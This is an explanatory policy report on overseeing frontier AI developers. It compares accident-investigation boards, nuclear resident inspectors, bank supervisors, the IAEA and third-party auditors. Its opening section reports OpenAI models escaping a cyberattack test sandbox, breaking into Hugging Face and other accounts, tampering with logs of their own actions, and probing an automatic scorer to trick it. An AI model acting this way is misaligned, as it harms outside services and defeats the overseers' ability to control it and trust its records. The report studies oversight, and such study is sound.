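Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when they escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the site. The public learned about it in stages:

- On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The company didn't know whose it was, and had reported the attack to law enforcement.
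- On 21 July OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. A week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services.
- On 29 July Hugging Face published a technical account.
- On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, published 91 pages of their own.

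It is still unclear when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible for the attack. According to OpenAI's report, as described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe, and found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were to blame. But *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Fox Business) reports that two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised this on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement. By OpenAI's dates, it told the public within about a day of finding out, but if the Reuters sources are right, it took five days.

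No reporting law prompted the disclosure. A California official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of the state's law, Mission Local reports. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the exclusion covers the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena think it probably doesn't cover this one. They think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. In Europe the reporting duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, so it may not cover the unreleased model that led the attack, though Sol's part in the attack weakens that excuse. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

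A shorter deadline would have made little difference if it had run from 20 July, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day, well within even a 72-hour limit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the breach, so a shorter deadline would have mattered if it had run from the first warnings.

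The outside review was valuable because it corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the models broke in to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Outside questioning had also discredited Microsoft's theory about its stolen key.

OpenAI set the limits of the review. Forlini says it covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out May, when the first irregular activity occurred. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. This limited access was better than none, but the NTSB would not let an airline choose which maintenance records to hand over.

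### What an investigation board could have required

The August reports left some of the most useful questions unanswered. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* asks who authorised OpenAI to restart its tests on 8 July, and whether anyone passed on what staff had noticed in late May. OpenAI's report also leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the models, which would help show whether it had pushed them towards cheating.

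A board with the NTSB's powers could have subpoenaed the instructions, the staff's messages and the logs from May onwards, and interviewed the people who approved the tests. It could have made OpenAI, Hugging Face and the supplier of the software through which the models escaped parties to the investigation. The NTSB usually publishes its first facts within about 30 days, which would have been mid-August in this case. An AI board would need permission to withhold details of security flaws until they are fixed. It would also need rules to keep records out of a model's reach, because the agents tampered with the logs of their own actions.

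The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board as early as 2017. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities need investigative powers, since they often won't know what to ask until after a serious event. Arnold and Llerena also want developers to report incidents involving models that the public can't use, which are often the most capable.

One objection is that officials can already investigate. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a joint demand from 15 states on 3 August. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and Delaware served a subpoena in the autumn, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). A Senate subcommittee is also investigating, according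 to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026). Requests without legal force have achieved less. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the logs members of Congress had requested.

The subpoenas give the states power to obtain evidence. But an attorney general's job is to decide whether someone broke the law, so OpenAI has good reason to answer through its lawyers and say no more than it must. The states also don't have to publish an account of the cause that other developers could learn from.

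Alabama's approach is far from NASA's. The state has subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state may only want to find out which warnings the company ignored, but an engineer who notices something odd in the next test now has a reason not to put it in writing.

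## Can inspectors work inside a company without being captured by it?

Inspectors who work inside a company don't need a subpoena to learn what an engineer noticed last week. American nuclear plants and large banks have inspectors like this, who find many faults but are less good at getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, who had not yet taken any enforcement action over them. Capture explains some failures of this kind, but caution and slow decisions seem to explain at least as many.

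### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, keeps at least two *resident inspectors* at each plant, where they work full time and have an office. On an ordinary day, according to the NRC, they read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded earlier. Employees can also bring safety concerns to them. The NRC's predecessor began trying this at a few plants in 1974. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC expanded it quickly, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

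Resident inspectors report to NRC managers, and the commission can order a plant's owner to shut a reactor down. It did so in March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after a tip-off that control-room operators were sleeping on night shifts, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. The operators had been sleeping on shift for months even though the plant had resident inspectors. In a June 2026 manual, the NRC tells residents at nuclear fuel facilities to spread some of their visits over nights and weekends, including the hours between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

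In 2001 the NRC had the same power but did not use it. Its staff suspected cracks in the top of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring, and the two sides settled on mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole through the vessel's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to wait largely to spare the company money, but the NRC's chairman disputed this.

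### Supervisors at large banks

Bank supervisors spend most of their time reading and asking questions. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. A team reads daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and meets everyone from directors to specialists in a single business. It also examines particular subjects in more depth. Some of these examinations are "horizontal", meaning that supervisors examine the same subject at several banks and compare the answers.

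A bank remains responsible for its own risks. The Federal Reserve's job is to make sure the bank has strong processes for finding and managing those risks, though supervisors also form their own view of its finances (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017, *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*). An AI supervisor working this way would start by examining how a developer decides that a model is safe, and would repeat a test itself only if a result looked odd.

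Supervisors who find a problem can escalate from a "matter requiring attention" or a "matter requiring immediate attention" to a lower rating for the bank, a written agreement, or a formal order. In 2018 the Federal Reserve forbade Wells Fargo to grow until it improved its controls, and kept the limit in place for seven years. That order was public and followed a scandal over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission.

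Most supervisory action happens in private. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, attributes the secrecy partly to supervisors' reliance on confidential information from banks. Secrecy makes it easier for a bank to admit a weakness, and publishing the weakness might start a run. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell a patient supervisor from a captured one until something goes wrong.

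### Would continuous supervision suit AI?

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. Wills would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and spread good safety practices among companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

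Placing inspectors inside a company means supervising the company instead of approving its products. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

Supervision is expensive and gives officials a lot of discretion, so its use in banking is not enough to justify it for AI. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the paper behind the shorter article, Wills argues for supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. Five features of banking and nuclear power help to justify supervision in those industries, and they apply to AI to different degrees.

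**Companies can game fixed tests.** If a developer knows which questions a regulator will ask, it can train a model to do well on them without making it safer in general. A supervisor can ask for something unexpected, such as the results of tests the company ran but didn't report. This advantage of supervision applies to AI at least as well as to banks.

**The business is hard to understand from outside.** Even the people who train frontier models understand them poorly, so a team that studies one company for years should learn things that an occasional visitor would miss. But AI supervisors would have no agreed measure of a model's safety, whereas nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged and bankers have standard measures of possible losses. The lack of an agreed measure is a reason to give AI supervisors discretion, but it would also make their decisions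 easier for a company to dispute.

Conditions can get worse quickly. This is probably the best argument for supervising AI companies, because they use their models internally before releasing them. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 February and plans to release it on 1 July. A 30-day review before release would begin on 1 June. By then the company's researchers could have spent four months using the model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. If the model sabotaged that work, or if somebody stole the model, the reviewers would arrive too late, whereas a supervisor could start asking questions in February.

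A supervisor reading OpenAI's logs in May, for example, might have asked about the first irregular activity weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Outside evaluators already get some access to AI companies, but mostly on terms the companies set.

**The cost of supervision is justified if the risks are anything like as large as the developers themselves say.** Six developers with 20 supervisors each would need 120 people. At a generous $500,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $60 million a year, which is less than a draft House bill implied for CAISI. Finding 120 people with the right skills would be harder than finding the money.

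There are few frontier AI companies to supervise while training stays expensive. If there were many more, supervisors would have to choose which ones deserved a full team.

Wills acknowledges that companies may not know what they have to do to satisfy a supervisor, and that a supervisor with access to their secrets becomes a target for hackers. Examining models on the developer's premises, without taking copies away, would reduce the hacking risk, but it would also put supervisors in the same building as the people they are supposed to judge.

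### Capture by money and by outlook

Regulatory capture can work through money. An examiner who hopes to earn three times as much at the bank next year has a reason not to annoy it. It can also work through a shared outlook, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. Examiners who spend every day with bankers may come to see problems as bankers do, especially if they admire them. The bank doesn't have to offer an examiner anything, and the examiner may sincerely believe the bank is right.

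In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why it had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim found that examiners deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up inside the Fed. One employee thought capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

AI supervisors would be exposed to both kinds of capture. Developers can pay far more than a government, and many people qualified to supervise them have worked for them or have friends who do. Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from knowledge, because an expert who thinks a risk is exaggerated may be correct.

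Regulators have tried several remedies:

- **Rotation.** The NRC moves resident inspectors on after at most seven years. It also discourages them from attending social events with plant employees.
- **Cooling-off periods.** A federal bank examiner who has led the supervision of a bank must generally wait a year before working for it.
- **Outside checks.** Residents at fuel facilities spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and horizontal examinations bring in people who have seen how other banks handle the same problem.
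- **Overlapping supervisors.** Two agencies examine the same company, so a bank would have to win over both.

There is reasonable evidence for the last of these. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed timetable. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2014 that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Since the timetable set who examined a bank and when, the federal supervisors can't simply have been visiting worse banks. A second set of examiners therefore caught problems that the first had let pass, or at least judged them more strictly.

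The same study found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the states' leniency. Another 2014 study, by David Lucca and colleagues, found that more regulators left for the industry in periods of stricter enforcement. Banks may want to hire people who know the rules well, in which case a reputation for strictness could help an examiner's career. These results don't rule out capture by money in particular cases, but they suggest a cooling-off period would fix only part of the problem. It might also put off good candidates, which matters a lot if the regulator already struggles to hire.

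Rotation also has a drawback. In 1997 the NRC noted that its resident inspectors had less experience on average than before and that departures had risen for four years in a row. Its staff had to weigh inspectors' objectivity against their knowledge of the plant. There is little direct evidence for the right balance, and the seven-year limit is probably a guess.

Close supervision still seems to help despite these problems. The biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, even when similar banks in other districts don't. In a 2020 paper, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the New York Fed, used this difference to show that the banks with more attention had safer loans and did not grow more slowly or earn less. That is evidence about typical years, and weaker evidence about whether supervisors can prevent a rare disaster.

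### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into long-term bonds and similar securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 for every $100 invested once new bonds pay 4%. Rates rose sharply in 2022. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

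On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to take out another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. The bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had marked twelve for immediate attention, and the oldest dated from June 2019. Six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money.

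The supervisors were less well informed than the number of findings suggests. About a dozen of the findings concerned computer systems and data security. Only one, from November 2022, was about how the bank modelled its interest-rate risk, although the bank had been breaching its own limits on that risk, on and off, since 2017. In April 2022 the bank responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their money in their accounts, which lowered the measured risk without lowering the actual risk. An AI company that failed its own safety threshold could do much the same by redefining the test, and a supervisor would need to notice and object.

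Supervisors were also slow to act on what they did know. In August 2022 they lowered the bank's ratings for the first time in at least five years. They then spent more than seven months on a written agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it. In 2021 they had told the bank to expect an agreement about its information technology, but they dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

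The reasons for the delay are still in dispute. In interviews for the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. The number of supervisors also fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The review partly blamed the looser rules that followed a 2018 law.

Starling, a consulting firm, reached a different conclusion in a September 2026 review for the Federal Reserve. It said the 2018 law had not caused the delays and blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. In its second interim review, the firm blamed the division of authority between the Federal Reserve's board in Washington and its regional banks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*. Senators on the Banking Committee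 had complained in June 2026 that the firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who led the loosening of the rules. The Federal Reserve announced the September findings without releasing the full report, so outsiders could not check the evidence.

According to both accounts, supervisors had serious concerns but did not force the bank to act in time. There is little sign that the bank influenced them to be lenient. Its chief executive did sit on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank, but those directors have no role in supervision.

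Some of the usual remedies for capture were in place and didn't help. A new team of about 20 people replaced the previous team of eight in 2021. It needed time to learn about the bank, and it hesitated to criticise a company that colleagues had just rated as satisfactory. Staff from Washington also checked the San Francisco Fed's work, and rated its supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022. But the same staff helped to agree the banks' ratings, so they were partly reviewing their own decisions.

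A better remedy for this kind of failure might be to make restrictions the default when supervisors don't decide. Since 1991 American law has required regulators to restrict a bank when its capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank didn't trigger that rule because its official capital figures left out most of the losses on its bonds. An AI law could set a deadline instead. If an urgent finding stayed open for, say, 90 days, the developer would have to stop using the model internally unless a named official signed an extension. Supervisors could still be too lenient, but it would be clear who had approved each extension.

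The Federal Reserve has chosen a milder change. According to *Once*, its examiners must now send senior officials monthly reports on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. The Federal Reserve has also cut its supervision division by about 30%.

### How the IAEA inspects countries

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does a similar job with much less authority. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and agree to let the agency check their nuclear material. These checks are called *safeguards*. A country declares what it has and where, and inspectors verify the declaration with measurements, samples, cameras and seals.

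The core of the system is a kind of bookkeeping. For each site and period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 110 kg and ends with 401 kg. The first two figures add up to 520 kg and the last two to 511 kg, so 9 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so it would want an explanation quickly.

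Measurement errors make this harder at big plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kg a year and inspectors could measure that amount to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also need cameras and seals.

The bookkeeping also covers only what a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

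In North Korea, inspectors found a problem but could not make the country cooperate. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It refused a special inspection the following year, expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their job well, but the IAEA can only report a country to the United Nations Security Council, whose members have to agree on what to do.

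| Question | NRC | Federal Reserve | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseers? | The president appoints five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, and dismissed one in 2025; managers assign the inspectors | The president appoints the governors, with the Senate's consent; regional banks hire most examiners | Member states choose the director general; a country can reject particular inspectors |
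| Who pays them? | Mostly plant owners and other licence holders, through compulsory fees | The Federal Reserve's own income, mainly interest | Member states |
| What may they see? | The plant, its records and its staff | Almost any record, and staff at every level | Declared material and sites, and more if the country has agreed |
| What may they stop? | A reactor | Unsafe practices, and a bank's growth | Nothing |
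| Who may overrule them? | Commissioners can overrule inspectors, and courts the commission | Officials in Washington can block a regional bank's enforcement action; courts can overturn orders | A country can refuse entry or leave the treaty |

### Altman's international agency for AI

Altman has been citing the IAEA since at least May 2023, when he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like it for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency they proposed would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies could use their models. Altman's 2026 proposal for a US-led forum relies more on rewards.

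The main objection is that AI has nothing like plutonium to count. An inventory would show that 9 kg of plutonium was missing, but it wouldn't show that someone had copied a model, because the original would still be there. The copy is also easy to hide. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards.

Inspectors could count chips instead. Few companies make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. This might detect a huge training run that a country had not declared. But a chip training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need records of what the chips had been doing. Countries and companies would be much more reluctant to hand over those records than to let inspectors count chips. Counting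 chips would also do nothing about a model that had already been trained and copied.

Getting countries to consent to inspections might be an even bigger problem than verification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China are exempt, though each voluntarily lets the IAEA inspect some civilian sites. An AI agency would have to start with these two countries, because they have most of the frontier developers. Access to American models could persuade a country without its own to accept inspectors, as help with civilian nuclear power once did. China trains its own models, so it would give up more secrecy for a smaller reward.

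## What happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors?

No American law puts inspectors inside an AI company. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to hire an outside firm for an annual audit, which is a cheaper form of oversight, and six large AI companies have promised to hire auditors before then. In other industries, auditors who depended on their clients have often been lenient with them. An experiment in India made factory auditors far more honest, but the factories no longer chose or paid them.

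### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, the most polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

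The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Other technicians went back to a random fifth of the sites and measured the pollution again.
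- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were breaking the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when in fact 59% were. A suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Their plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a regulator that could shut them down.

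Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they were more honest under the new one. The change therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from hiring better people. But the experiment can't show which incentive mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all started together. A government that copied only central payment might get much less than the 80% improvement.

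Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. Gujarat's pollution limits were numerical, and a second technician could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. A second evaluator could likewise rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but there is no similar way to check a developer's judgement that the overall risk is low.

### Enron and the law that followed

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron from the 1980s. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Late in 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years, and within weeks it was bankrupt. Some of Andersen's specialists had objected to Enron's accounting. When Enron complained about one of them, Carl Bass, Andersen stopped him from advising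 on Enron's accounts.

A client can matter much more to the partners who handle its account than to the audit firm as a whole, which weakens a common defense of company-paid audits, that no single client is worth an auditor's reputation. Enron paid Andersen $52 million, only about 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion, so the firm had good reason to be strict. But Enron was a hugely important client for the Houston partners who dealt with it. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

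Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts the relationship between an auditor and its client in several ways:

- The auditor can't sell the client most kinds of consulting, such as designing its accounting systems or valuing its assets.
- The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to others after five years.
- A committee of outside directors hires and oversees the auditor, instead of the executives who prepare the accounts.
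- Someone from the audit team must generally wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client.

The company still pays its auditor, though, and can keep the same firm for decades. In 2011 the new overseer of auditors suggested making companies change audit firms regularly. The House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule, and the overseer dropped the idea.

### Who audits the auditors?

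That overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that Sarbanes-Oxley created. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members, can dismiss them, approves its budget and can overturn its penalties. The PCAOB's money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so an auditor can't reduce its funding by switching to another overseer. Its inspectors read the working papers behind an audit, and the board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies.

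In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had signed 39% of the opinions it examined without enough evidence to support them, down from 46% a year earlier. The rate at the four largest American firms was 20%. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so these figures overstate how often ordinary audits lack evidence, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. Even so, 20% is high for firms that the PCAOB had been inspecting for about twenty years.

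Inspection seems to improve audits. For years, China and some other countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business or had weak financial controls.

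Some auditors have cheated on inspections too. From 2015, people KPMG had hired from the PCAOB helped it obtain secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff revised the files in advance. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

The PCAOB's position has weakened. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure didn't belong in a budget bill. The SEC pushed out the board's chair that summer and appointed a new chair and three members in January 2026. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9%.

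### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the borrowers have paid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and needed a high rating to sell them. A bank could approach several agencies and hire the most generous one, just as a drug company could look for a lenient review board. The official inquiry into the crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and that it later downgraded 83% of them.

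Payment by issuers was only part of the problem. The rating agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake.

An earlier episode isolates the effect of payment better. Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while it was the only one charging companies. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's switched, because its ratings rose. They rose only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in large fees.

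### The audits planned for AI

Three American plans would have outsiders audit AI developers, and in all of them the developer chooses the auditor.

| Question | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act (a bill) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer, within rules on conflicts of interest | The developer; the largest would also need a licensed organisation | The company |
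| Against what standard? | The law's requirements, including the developer's own published safety framework | Standards aimed at catastrophic risk | The company's own controls |
| Who reads the report? | Two state offices; the public gets a redacted copy | For the largest developers, the Commerce Department would hear of an urgent danger within 72 hours | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a failure? | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem; there is no legal penalty |

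Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, and the audits start on 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each departure from it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

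Under Illinois's frontier AI bill, an auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law. But a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year, so the auditor's future income may still depend on the result.

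The developer also partly sets the standard it is audited against. The law requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which it would act. Suppose a framework says the company will hold back any model that gives "substantial" help with a biological weapon, and that its own staff will decide what counts as substantial. An auditor could check that the staff had run the tests and recorded a decision, and the company could pass even if most biologists would consider its threshold reckless.

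The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require an annual independent audit of developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. Licensing would give the government some leverage over these organisations, because one that lost its licence would lose every client required to use a licensed organisation. The bill would also require GAO to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry. Neither the Illinois law nor the accord has a similar check.

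The federal bill would replace the Illinois audits with its own. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its law only if the federal audits were at least as rigorous (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Congress would not need to meet that condition, because federal law can override state law.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee read all the reports. This is much like the way a listed company handles its accounts, except that the accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies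 should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes self-policing as one of the accord's terms.

The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check, and, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The task force that agreed the dates does have relevant experience, since its chair, Jay Clayton, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when it oversaw the PCAOB.

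The accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, as Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from formal qualifications, but the objection is sound. Under the accord, the consultants who designed a company's controls could also audit them, an arrangement like those Sarbanes-Oxley banned for financial audits.

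### METR inside Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that studied the Hugging Face incident, has done something close to an audit of a frontier developer. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers, test scores and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

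In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. However, the report opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

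The main public evidence for the estimate of two is a combined score on many benchmarks, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the public evidence alone is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace. METR also used estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the work down, but it couldn't publish them, so readers have to trust that they support the estimate.

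Halfway through the work, Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. An accountant whose client did that would normally have to qualify the audit opinion or refuse to give one, and the SEC generally doesn't accept a listed company's accounts in either case. METR could only disclose the change, which it did.

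METR has still been willing to criticise Anthropic. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

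*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks they would fail the independence rules for accountants. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

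METR refused payment but still was not fully independent. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Central funding alone would not solve this problem, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

In October Anthropic offered METR a more permanent arrangement. According to a Ukrainian news story, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than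 those of the November assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything not already public. But a category such as model architectures could still cover a lot of what matters.

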